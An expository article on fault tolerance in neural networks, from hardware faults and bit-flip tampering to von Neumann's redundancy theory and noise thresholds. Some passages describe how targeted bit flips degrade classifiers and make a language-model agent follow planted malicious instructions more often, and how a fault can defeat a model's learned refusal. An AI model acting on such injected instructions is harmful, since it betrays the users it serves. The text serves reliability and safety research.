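# Can Neural Networks Guarantee Their Behavior When Components Fail or Are Tampered With?

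## Kinds of fault and what a guarantee would have to say

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep giving correct results while some of its parts are broken. Engineers usually achieve it through redundancy, which means using more components than the task would need if nothing ever failed. Digital circuits have had a mathematical theory of redundancy since 1952, when John von Neumann lectured on building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Neural networks, the trained programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, contain millions or billions of parts and have a reputation for tolerating the loss of a few. It is an open question whether anyone can prove, for a given network, that a behavior people rely on survives when parts fail or someone tampers with them. In a language model (a network trained to continue text), that behavior might be refusing harmful requests.

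Hardware errors can change a result without raising any alarm, which is called silent data corruption. Meta (2025), describing how it maintains its AI data centers, puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices and warns that corrupted outputs can bypass privacy or integrity policies. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ran alongside language model training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of processor that does most AI computing). The detector caught 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of these incidents had shown up as a visible training failure. Faults can also be caused deliberately. In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers changed a single bit of an image classifier's weights in GPU memory, and its accuracy fell from 80% to under 0.5%.

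### The parts of a network and of a circuit

The basic component of a neural network is the neuron, which on most hardware is a small calculation rather than a separate physical part. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its input. Training, usually by gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the outputs are good enough. The weights are then stored in memory as bits.

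Language models have two more parts, the residual stream and attention heads. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each word or word fragment (a "token") in the text. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The tutorial *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains that every head and neuron adds its own term to this stream. A broken head therefore corrupts one term in a long sum, but later layers all take that sum as input, so the error can spread.

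A logic gate is much simpler than a neuron. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A circuit is a set of gates in which the outputs of some are the inputs of others. A gate can err only by outputting a 0 in place of a 1 or the reverse, whereas a neuron's error can be any size. This is one reason results about circuits do not carry over unchanged to neural networks.

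The unit of failure is partly a choice. A designer can treat the whole machine that runs the network as the unit and keep several such machines in agreement, or treat each neuron as a unit that fails independently of the others. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) contrasts these options and takes the second, which suits chips that implement each neuron in hardware. The independence assumption fits a GPU less well, because one defect can cause many related errors. In one case that Lei and colleagues traced, a single defective matrix unit put errors at regular intervals across a large table of results, mostly in runs of four neighboring values.

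### How faults differ

In a crash fault, the component stops and outputs zero. In a Byzantine fault, a term from distributed computing, it outputs an arbitrary value, possibly the worst one for the system. Suppose a neuron has activation 0.8 and the next neuron gives it weight 0.5, so it contributes 0.4. After a crash it contributes 0, and after a Byzantine fault it might contribute −500. Weights can fail in the same two ways. A crashed weight is stuck at 0, while a Byzantine weight takes any other value. Real bit flips often fall between these extremes. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-bit weight that goes from 85 to −43 when its top bit flips, because that bit counts for −128. The error is large but bounded, since an 8-bit weight can't leave the range from −128 to 127.

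Faults also differ in how their location is chosen. A random fault strikes each component with a stated probability, while an adversary places a targeted fault wherever they want it, though the physical event may be identical. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one random weight of a language model and then had the model carry out tasks with software tools, in over 4,300 faulty runs. One of their benchmarks plants malicious instructions in the data the model reads and measures how often the model follows them. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, random faults barely changed the average attack success rate, which was 32.7% without faults and 32.5% with them. The team then reran the entire benchmark with one fault that had let an attack through. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, and from 57% to 92% in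 one group of tasks, while performance on the ordinary tasks stayed about the same (56% before, 58% after). This is a single fault, picked because it had already caused trouble, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. But it does show that an average over random faults can hide a harmful fault that an adversary would look for.

Faults also differ in duration. A transient fault happens once on healthy hardware, as when a cosmic ray upsets one calculation and the next run comes out right. A permanent fault remains, so if the stored copy of a weight has changed, every later calculation uses the wrong number. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, add intermittent faults, which recur at irregular intervals. Most earlier work on deep learning modeled transient faults, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), but the production evidence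 points toward lasting defects. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes silent corruption from transient faults as comparatively rare on Earth, and every incident that Lei and colleagues detected could be reproduced on the same GPU. One of those GPUs passed all its offline tests straight after a reboot and failed again a month later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, replayed the workloads that had exposed 23 defective GPUs and found error rates from 100% of replays down to one in a hundred million, so a lasting defect can cause errors so rarely that it looks like a transient fault.

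A transient hardware fault may have a permanent effect. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that when a fault occurs during training, the error sometimes fades and sometimes causes lasting damage by biasing later updates. For a deployed model, the most important guarantees concern faults that occur after training, when the weights are no longer being adjusted to compensate for the damage.

### The guarantee as a formal statement

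Write $N$ for the network and $N_f$ for the same network with fault pattern $f$, which specifies the components that fail and what each outputs instead. Let $X$ be a set of inputs, $F$ a set of fault patterns, and $P$ a property that an input and its output either have or lack. The guarantee is then

$$\text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } f \in F:\quad P(x, N_f(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

For random faults there is a version with a probability in it:

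$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad \Pr_f\,[\,P(x, N_f(x)) \text{ holds}\,] \ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where the stated fault probabilities determine how likely each $f$ is, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that one is prepared to accept. This version gives each input its own small chance of failure. A stricter one requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the damage is harmless for all inputs in $X$ at once. With permanent faults the stricter version is probably the one to want, since a single piece of damage then sits behind millions of requests and a determined user can hunt for the request on which the model fails.

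Zhang and colleagues use the first form almost exactly. Their $X$ is a condition on the input, their $P$ a condition on the output, and their $F$ contains every way of altering $m$ parameters (weights, or the constants that neurons add to their sums) by flipping at most $n$ bits in each. They prove that checking such a guarantee is NP-complete, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The size of $F$ gives a feel for the trouble. A network with $K$ parameters of $Q$ bits each has

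$$\binom{K}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{Q}{i}\right)^{m}$$

such patterns. With a million 8-bit parameters, there are 8 million ways to flip one bit in one of them, and about 32 trillion ways to flip one bit in each of two. If the 27 billion weights of the model that Rubey and colleagues tested take 16 bits each, there are over 3 trillion ways to flip two bits in just one weight. Some thousands of test runs can estimate an average over those patterns. They cannot rule out a bad one.

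The guarantee gets stronger as $X$ or $F$ grows, as $P$ becomes more demanding, or as $\delta$ shrinks. For images, $X$ might be a single photograph, or all photographs that differ from it by at most a small amount per pixel, and verifiers can handle sets of the second kind. Text is harder because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and there is no obvious notion of "nearby" that would group the harmful ones together. One can shrink $X$ to a fixed list of a few hundred harmful prompts, but then the guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside that list.

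If $F$ contains only the fault-free pattern, the guarantee reduces to ordinary verification of an undamaged network. If $F$ allows even one Byzantine neuron with no limit on its output, the guarantee is false for every network of the type that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui study, because the network's output is a weighted sum over the last layer and one sufficiently large term outweighs the rest. They get positive results by capping the value that a faulty neuron can transmit. The number of faults also matters. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), which injected random transient faults while language models were running, the share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight.

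A guarantee against targeted faults also yields one against random faults, but the converse does not hold. Suppose a proof covers any set of up to five failed components out of a million, and each component fails independently with probability one in a million. The probability that more than five fail is about 0.0006, so the guarantee holds for random faults with $\delta \approx 0.0006$. This calculation depends on the failures being independent, which they would not be with the defective matrix unit above.

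At the far end, $F$ could contain every possible setting of the weights, including one that makes the model comply with every request, so the guarantee would fail for any architecture. Retraining a model on new data belongs at this end because it can shift all the weights together toward a chosen behavior, even if each one moves only slightly. Redundancy works because enough healthy components remain to outvote or outweigh the faulty ones, and no redundancy theorem covers the loss of most components. Retraining all the weights to remove a safety behavior is therefore not component corruption in the sense used for these guarantees, and protecting against it requires other methods.

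### Why safety makes P hard to state

For El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, $P$ is the condition that the output stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the function the network should compute. For a classifier, $P$ can be the condition that the right class keeps the highest score. Both conditions can be checked with arithmetic. One can also relax $P$ to let the error grow in a controlled way with the damage, which Kulakov and colleagues call graceful degradation and distinguish from fault tolerance proper. They also rightly treat robustness to noisy inputs as separate, because input noise enlarges $X$ without changing $F$.

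A guarantee that the model refuses harmful requests, however, requires somebody to decide which requests are harmful and which replies are refusals. Measuring distance helps little with either decision. Two refusals may share almost no words, and a tiny change in the model's output numbers can change the first word of a reply from "Sorry" to "Sure". Refusal is still the usual test case because researchers have measured it more than any other safety behavior.

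The value of $P$ depends on which replies count as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labelers graded replies from 1 (explicit refusal) through 2 (evasion), 3 (partial compliance with caveats) and 4 (compliance with reservations) to 5 (full compliance). Replies graded 3 or higher counted as harmful because they tried to comply, even if the information in them was wrong. Another team could reasonably choose a different threshold or require accurate information, which would change $P$ without any change in the model.

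Testing requires grading more replies than people can handle, so researchers mostly use other language models, known as judges. Against 6,642 human labels on replies from models under attack, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did little better than chance. One judge scored 45% on one model's replies to plain harmful prompts and 58% on another's. These were hard cases because the study labeled only replies that a further judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out many obvious refusals. Even so, pooling the judges did not make them reliable. On some prompts they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, which a majority vote cannot correct.

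Judges do better under easier conditions. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 164 of 300 replies safe and a judge rated 150 safe, though similar totals can hide disagreement over individual replies. Accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. So in practice, $P$ tends to become "judge $J$ labels this reply a refusal". That condition is at least precise enough to prove things about in principle, but the proof would treat $J$'s mistakes as correct labels.

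$P$ also has to cover replies that neither help nor refuse. In the benchmark with planted instructions, Rubey and colleagues found that in between 1.3% and 11.3% of faulty runs, depending on the model, the model repeated a single token endlessly. A model in that state would satisfy a $P$ that only forbids helping a would-be poisoner, even though it is useless to everyone else, so a useful $P$ must also require sensible answers to harmless requests.

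### Fail-open and fail-closed

After a partial failure, a fail-open system permits what it should block, while a fail-closed system still blocks it. For example, an electric lock is fail-open if it needs power to stay shut and fail-closed if it needs power to open. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) apply these terms to refusal. They point out that designers of traditional systems specify safety mechanisms explicitly, often so that a partial failure results in denial. A language model learns to refuse during training, and nobody specifies the mechanism's internal structure. Coalson and Hong classify current refusal mechanisms as fail-open.

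Suppose a toy network complies with every request unless a "harm" neuron is active. If that neuron crashes, its output is zero and the network complies with everything. If the network instead refuses unless a "harmless" neuron is active, the same crash makes it refuse everything, which is safe but useless. A Byzantine fault defeats both designs, because the faulty neuron can output whatever value makes the network comply. To mask the fault, so that the network still refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones, it needs other neurons that can do the same job and a way of combining their outputs that one faulty neuron cannot control.

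## Building reliable circuits by majority vote

A majority vote combines several outputs so that no single faulty component controls the result. But in a machine made entirely of unreliable parts, the component that counts the votes is unreliable too. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compares this problem to asking who will watch the watchman. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), a set of lectures published in 1956, offers two solutions. The first triples the circuit and votes at every step, and the second carries each signal on thousands of wires at once.

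The components in both schemes are logic gates, which von Neumann calls organs. Each time a gate operates, it gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of its inputs and what the other gates do. We can assume that $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, because a gate that errs more often than that computes the opposite function with an error probability below 1/2.

### How errors pile up

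Take a memory cell made of one gate whose output runs back to its own input. Once the cell holds a 1, it should hold it forever. Let $\rho_s$ be the probability that it still holds the 1 after $s$ cycles. There are two ways for it to hold a 1 after the next cycle: it held a 1 and the gate worked, or it held a 0 and the gate erred. So

$$\rho_{s+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho_s + \varepsilon\,(1-\rho_s).$$

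Subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows that each cycle multiplies the distance from 1/2 by $1-2\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\rho_s - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)^s\left(\rho_0 - \tfrac12\right).$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a cell starts out right, the probability that it is still right is 68% after 50 cycles, 57% after 100 and 51% after 200. By then the cell carries almost no information about what was stored in it. Von Neumann stresses that this is worse than a cell that is always wrong, because one could invert that cell to get the right answer.

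A long chain of gates loses reliability in the same way unless something along the chain corrects the errors. Even with correction, a circuit that outputs its answer on a single wire errs with probability at least $\varepsilon$, because the last gate errs with probability $\varepsilon$ however good its inputs are.

### Three copies and a vote

Build three copies of a circuit, give all three the same input, and connect their outputs to a majority gate, which outputs whichever value at least two of its inputs have. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of them are wrong is

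$$3\eta^2(1-\eta) + \eta^3 = 3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3.$$

The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate errs. Adding the two cases gives the new error probability:

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If each gate has an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a circuit is wrong 20% of the time, one majority vote over three copies of the circuit reduces the error to 11.2%. Feeding three of these voted circuits into another majority gate reduces it to 4.4%, and the third and fourth rounds reduce it to 1.6% and 1.07%. With more rounds, the error levels off at 1.03%, just above the error rate of a single gate. Four rounds of voting require 81 copies of the original circuit and 40 majority gates.

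To see where the process settles in general, look for the values of $\eta$ that a vote leaves unchanged. One is always $\eta = 1/2$, because voting among coin flips gives a coin flip. Dividing that solution out of the equation $\eta^* = \eta$ leaves a quadratic with the solutions

$$\eta = \frac12\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{1-6\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}}\right).$$

Any starting error below 1/2 settles at the smaller solution, which is about $\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the two solutions approach each other, and they meet at 1/2 when $\varepsilon = 1/6$. Beyond that, the square root has no real value, so 1/2 is the only fixed point left, and every vote adds more error than it removes. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a circuit that starts at 20% error goes to 26%, 30% and 33% in three rounds, and ends up at 50%.

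So 1/6 is the noise threshold for three-way voting. Von Neumann established the limit only for this way of correcting errors. In 1991, Hajek and Weller proved that it also holds for other arrangements of three-input gates, in circuits where each gate's output feeds at most one other gate.

### From voting to computing

The calculation above assumes that a gate's three inputs should agree, which is mostly not the case for gates that compute something. For example, a majority gate with inputs $x$, $y$ and a constant 0 computes AND. If $x$ and $y$ should both be 1, a single wrong input is enough to flip the output. In this general case, the best simple bound on the output error is $\varepsilon + 3\eta$, which is always larger than $\eta$. Each computing step therefore raises the bound, and voting has to lower it before the next step.

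Von Neumann's proof builds the reliable circuit layer by layer. Suppose there is already a reliable version of everything below the last layer of gates, in which each output wire is wrong with probability at most $\eta_1$. Make three copies of it and vote on each wire. Then let the last layer compute from the voted wires. Its error is at most $\varepsilon$ plus three times the error after a vote, and if this is no larger than $\eta_1$, the same step works for the next layer and so for a circuit of any depth. Written out, the condition is

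$$4\varepsilon + 3(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta_1^2 - 2\eta_1^3) \le \eta_1.$$

The term $4\varepsilon$ comes from the computing gate and the three voting gates in front of it. An acceptable $\eta_1$ exists only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0073, and at that limit $\eta_1$ is 6%. If gates err 0.41% of the time, each wire is wrong at most 2% of the time. The gates in the example above, which err 1% of the time, are reliable enough for voting but not for this proof, because no $\eta_1$ below one half satisfies the condition.

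Von Neumann does not treat the figure 0.0073 as absolute, because a designer could vote more than once between computing steps. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) analyzes a similar scheme built from minority gates, which output the opposite of a majority gate. Alternating one correcting step with one computing step tolerates an error rate of about 1.6% per gate and roughly doubles the circuit's depth (the number of gates on the longest path from input to output). With more correcting steps per computing step, the scheme tolerates error rates up to about 9.5%.

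The number of gates is a more serious problem. Each layer of von Neumann's construction contains three copies of everything below it, so a circuit of depth $\mu$ grows by a factor of about $3^\mu$. That factor is 59,049 for a depth of 10. For a depth of 160, which von Neumann considers unremarkable for an ordinary calculation, it is about $2 \times 10^{76}$. He notes that this is somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

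This copying is meant to keep the votes independent. If two of the three wires entering a vote depend on the same earlier gate, one error in that gate can make both wires wrong, and they will outvote the correct third. Formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds at most one other gate, avoid this problem because the inputs to any gate come from separate parts of the circuit. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, relies on this property and points out that it can fail when a gate's output feeds several others. Real circuits routinely reuse outputs this way because they then need fewer gates.

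### Bundles of wires

The second scheme, multiplexing, avoids both the exponential cost and the floor at $\varepsilon$. It replaces every wire with a bundle of $N$ wires ($N$ now denotes a number of wires, not a network). The designer picks a small fraction $\Delta$. A bundle counts as a 1 if at least a share $1-\Delta$ of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most a share $\Delta$ do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. With $\Delta = 0.07$, a bundle of 1,000 wires counts as a 1 if at least 930 of them carry a 1. Because no single last gate decides the answer, the error can drop far below $\varepsilon$. This holds only while the answer stays in a bundle, because a device that reads the bundle as one bit can itself fail.

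A computation on bundles uses $N$ ordinary gates side by side. The first gate takes the first wire of each input bundle, the second takes the second wire, and so on. Von Neumann calls this an executive organ. Its output is roughly right, but the errors in its inputs can add up. Suppose a majority organ works on bundles of five wires with $\Delta = 1/5$. Two input bundles carry a 1 with one wrong wire each, and the third carries a clean 0. If the two wrong wires are in different positions, only three of the five output wires carry a 1, which is too few for a valid 1 although all the inputs were valid. After a few such steps, the signal would be lost.

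A restoring organ therefore follows each executive organ. It splits every wire of the bundle into three, shuffles the resulting $3N$ wires, and feeds them in threes to $N$ majority gates. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the incoming wires is wrong and the gates work perfectly, about $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$ of the outgoing wires are wrong. This is the earlier voting formula, applied to the wires of a single bundle instead of copies of a circuit. An error level of 20% falls to 10.4% after one pass and 3% after two. Von Neumann compares this to electronic equipment in which some vacuum tubes perform logic and others only amplify the signal.

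The effect depends entirely on the shuffle. Without it, each majority gate would receive three copies of the same wire and pass any error on unchanged. The shuffle is a fixed permutation that must mix the wires well enough for the three inputs of a gate to behave like independent samples. Mixing matters even more when a circuit contains feedback, because an error that keeps returning to the gate it came from can persist indefinitely.

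The choice of permutation is the least finished part of the lectures. Von Neumann finds it plausible that most complicated permutations would work. He proposes a specific one for $N = 2^l$ wires, which labels each wire with $l$ binary digits and moves the last digit to the front, but he only surmises that it would work. Pippenger's 1986 lecture describes von Neumann's argument about how many components the scheme needs as heuristic, and credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the rigorous proof, published in 1977.

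### How large the bundles have to be

For his numerical estimates, von Neumann switches to NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1 and can build any circuit on their own. Restoration takes two layers of NAND gates because each layer also inverts the signal. One multiplexed gate therefore consists of an executive layer and two restoring layers of $N$ gates each, or $3N$ gates in all.

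Take gates with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and suppose that both input bundles should carry a 1 and have 7% of their wires wrong, the most that still counts as valid. The correct output is 0. Von Neumann's formulas give the following averages:

- After the executive layer about 13.9% of the wires are wrong, which is nearly the sum of the two input errors.
- The first restoring layer reduces this to 2.4%. A wire now comes out wrong mainly when both inputs of its gate are wrong, which is rare.
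- The second restoring layer brings the error back up to 5.2%, because here a single wrong input is enough.

The bundle enters with an error rate of 7% and leaves with 5.2%, so it is valid again with 1.8 percentage points to spare. The scheme depends on this margin, which shrinks as the gates get noisier. At $\varepsilon = 0.0107$ the average output error is about 7.0%, which leaves no margin. Larger bundles don't help at that point, so 0.0107 is the noise threshold of this construction. Other constructions tolerate more noise. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) proves that the exact threshold for formulas made of two-input NAND gates is $(3-\sqrt7)/4$, or about 0.089.

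Below the threshold, the size of the bundle decides how often chance uses up the margin. The share of wrong wires varies randomly around its average, and the typical variation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.005$, von Neumann finds that the margin amounts to $0.062\sqrt N$ standard deviations. The probability that one operation of the multiplexed gate malfunctions then follows from the normal distribution. A recalculation in the 2010 edition of the lectures gives slightly higher values than his:

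| Wires per bundle | Probability of malfunction (von Neumann) | Recalculated from his formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

In the first row, with a thousand wires per bundle, the multiplexed gate fails about 3% of the time, while a single gate inside it fails 0.5% of the time. The multiplexed gate only becomes more reliable than a single gate at around 2,000 wires. Its failure probability then continues to fall exponentially with the size of the bundle.

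Von Neumann applies this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. The tubes operate $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ times in eight hours, so each operation may fail with a probability of at most $7 \times 10^{-14}$. Achieving this requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. With $3N$ gates for each original one, the machine would need about 105 million tubes. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

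Von Neumann also tries rough figures for the human brain, with $10^{13}$ components and one serious error in 10,000 years, and gets bundles of about 28,000 wires. Because the error rate falls exponentially with bundle size, even very different requirements lead to bundles of around 20,000 wires. Shannon quotes the resulting redundancy as 60,000 to 1. Von Neumann thought this much redundancy impractical for the technology of his day, though not unreasonable for nerve cells.

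These figures are for gates that fail once in 200 operations. More reliable gates leave a wider margin and need smaller bundles, so the figures don't show how much redundancy a modern chip would need.

### Votes with more than three inputs

A vote among five or seven copies should tolerate more noise than a vote among three. Let $\Theta_n(\eta)$ be the probability that more than half of $2n+1$ independent inputs are wrong when each is wrong with probability $\eta$. The output error is then

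$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\Theta_n(\eta).$$

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, finds the threshold with a neat geometric argument. As before, $\eta = 1/2$ is always a fixed point. The curve of $\eta^*$ against $\eta$ bends upward between 0 and 1/2, and it starts above the diagonal, at height $\varepsilon$. It can dip below the diagonal before reaching 1/2 only if it is steeper than the diagonal when it arrives there. Voting therefore helps exactly when the slope at 1/2 is greater than 1. The slope of $\Theta_n$ at that point is

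$$C(n) = 2^{-2n}(2n+1)\binom{2n}{n},$$

so the condition is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,C(n) > 1$, or

$$\varepsilon < \frac12\left(1 - \frac{1}{C(n)}\right).$$

For three inputs, $n = 1$ and $C(1) = \tfrac14 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 1.5$, which again gives the threshold of 1/6. For five inputs, $C(2) = \tfrac1{16} \cdot 5 \cdot 6 = 1.875$ and the threshold is about 0.233. The threshold rises to 0.271 for seven inputs and 0.365 for 21. For large $n$, $C(n)$ grows like $2\sqrt{n/\pi}$, so the threshold approaches 1/2 without reaching it.

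Evans and Schulman (2003) had already proved a stronger result in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, although Sun presents the formula as new. They showed that, for any odd number of inputs per gate, formulas made of noisy gates can reliably compute every function if $\varepsilon$ is below this value, and cannot reliably compute some functions otherwise.

Larger votes also work faster. In the earlier example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a starting error of 20%, two rounds of five-way voting use 25 copies and reach 1.3%. Three rounds of three-way voting use 27 copies and reach 1.6%. If the target is 2%, a single vote among 13 copies is enough. (A general bound that Sun derives guarantees it only for 23.)

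Comparisons like these assume that a 13-input majority gate errs no more often than a three-input one. That seems optimistic, since a gate with more inputs usually has more parts that can fail. A single output wire also can't have a lower error rate than the gate that counts the votes, however many votes there are.

### What the proof takes for granted

Von Neumann's result relies heavily on the assumption that faults are independent, which he admits is unrealistic. A gate's error rate may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings, and will probably differ from gate to gate. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (Oestereich and Galvão, 2018) similarly criticizes the assumption that error rates don't depend on the input.

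Part of the assumption can be dropped. Von Neumann mentions a weaker condition, under which faults may depend on one another and on the state of the circuit, as long as no gate's chance of erring exceeds $\varepsilon$ in any situation. Pippenger's 1986 scheme works under essentially this condition. A three-way vote then needs $\varepsilon$ below 1/9 instead of 1/6, because one can no longer count on gate errors to occasionally correct a wrong majority.

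Even the milder condition excludes failures with a common cause, where one failure makes the next one likely. Suppose that three copies are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, so that a majority of them is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If a defect also makes all the copies wrong together in 0.1% of runs, the error rate can't fall below 0.1%, however many copies vote. The defective matrix unit that Lei and colleagues traced is a fault of this kind, and copies that run on the same chip may well share its defects.

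Adversaries deliberately cause errors that are not independent. They can defeat a triplicated circuit by corrupting two of the three copies, or just the last majority gate. Multiplexing is harder to attack, since the number of wires an adversary must corrupt grows with the size of the bundle. But the numbers above still don't apply, because an adversary who knows the wiring can choose which wires to corrupt. If a random 10% of the wires entering a restoring organ are wrong, about 2.8% of its outputs are wrong. If an adversary chooses the 10%, up to 15% of the outputs could be wrong, since each wrong wire feeds three majority gates and two wrong inputs are enough to make a gate's output wrong. Reaching 15% requires a shuffle that lets the wrong wires meet in pairs at the gates.

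Larger bundles can protect against permanent random damage. The theorem bounds the failure probability for each input separately, whereas a broken gate stays broken for every input. But this probability falls exponentially with $N$, so enlarging the bundles can keep its sum over all possible inputs small. The bundle size only has to grow in proportion to the input length. For the $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens mentioned earlier, von Neumann's formula gives bundles of about six million wires. This figure is only a rough order of magnitude, because it stretches his approximation well beyond the range he used it for.

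The proof also requires a known circuit, because von Neumann's method starts from a complete wiring diagram drawn as if all gates were perfect. The designer counts the gate operations in the calculation, divides the acceptable failure probability by that number, looks up the required bundle size, and replaces every gate with its multiplexed version. The new circuit computes the same function as the original.

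A chip running a neural network is such a circuit, so in principle the theorem applies to it, provided that the stored weights get the same protection as the gates. The guarantee would then cover everything the network does, including refusal, without anyone having to define refusal first. It would also preserve the network's mistakes, so if the undamaged model answers a harmful request, the protected one would too. The same is true of voting among identical copies of a whole model.

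If the neurons themselves are the components, the third assumption, that signals are discrete, fails. Restoration works because a wire has only two legitimate values, so a bundle at 90% was almost certainly meant to be at 100%. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024) state the general requirement in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*. A correcting operation needs at least two stable fixed points, one for each meaningful value, and the computing gates must leave every signal close enough to the right one. They extend the theory to signals with more than two values, but only finitely many. A neuron's activation can be any number in a range, so if it comes out as 0.37 when it should have been 0.38, a restoring organ cannot detect the error from the signal.

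Von Neumann considered an analog version, in which the share of active wires in a bundle represents a number between 0 and 1. With $N$ wires in a bundle, each operation has a random error of around $1/\sqrt N$, or roughly 1% for the largest bundles in his examples. He concluded that after a moderate number of operations the results would look more like random samples than mathematics. He proposed restoring the signal to the nearest of several fixed levels, which makes it discrete again. He did not consider the problem insurmountable for the brain, where a signal may pass through only about ten nerve cells between the senses and the muscles.

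Restoration also has to happen repeatedly, and how often depends on the gates. Pippenger's 1988 paper estimates the share of layers that must correct errors when errors are rare, for circuits that compute with parity gates (whose output changes whenever any one input changes). For gates that fail once in a million operations, his formula gives about one layer in six. As the error rate approaches 1/6, nearly all the layers have to correct errors and almost none are left to compute. In von Neumann's circuits, the designer calculates where the restoring layers must go and puts them there. Nobody does this in an ordinary neural network, so the only way to find out whether some of its layers suppress errors is to measure them.

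## How much noise a circuit can bear and what redundancy costs

Von Neumann's constructions stop working at error rates of around one percent, and Pippenger's at nearly ten percent. Other designs might tolerate more noise, so these figures don't establish a limit for all circuits. Evans and Schulman proved such a limit, regardless of wiring, by tracking how much information about an input can reach the output. Sun works through their proof step by step.

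### Information lost at every gate

The mutual information between two bits measures how much knowing one of them reduces the uncertainty about the other. If the first bit is a fair coin flip and the second is a perfect copy, it is 1 bit. If the two are independent, it is 0. A copy that is wrong with probability $\eta$ carries $1-h(\eta)$ bits, where

$$h(\eta) = -\eta\log_2\eta - (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta).$$

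A copy that is wrong 1% of the time carries 0.92 bits, and one that is wrong 40% of the time carries only 0.03.

Evans and Schulman proved that a gate with error probability $\varepsilon$ passes on at most a fraction $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of the information that its inputs hold about any earlier bit. The square comes from the way information depends on the error probability. With $u = 1-2\eta$, the information in a noisy copy of a coin flip is

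$$1-h(\eta) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{u^2}{2} + \frac{u^4}{12} + \frac{u^6}{30} + \dots\right).$$

A noisy gate multiplies $u$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, just as each cycle did in von Neumann's memory cell. The first term therefore shrinks by a factor of exactly $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, and the later terms shrink by more. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues use this series in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* to give a short proof of a closely related result. The bound is almost exact for weak signals, where $u$ is small. Strong signals lose more information than the bound requires. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a perfect copy drops from 1 bit to 0.92, whereas the bound allows 0.96.

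The direction of the errors matters too. Let $a$ be the probability that a gate turns a 0 into a 1, and $b$ the probability that it turns a 1 into a 0. Sun gives the largest fraction that such a gate can pass on as

$$c = 1 - \left(\sqrt{b(1-a)} + \sqrt{a(1-b)}\right)^2.$$

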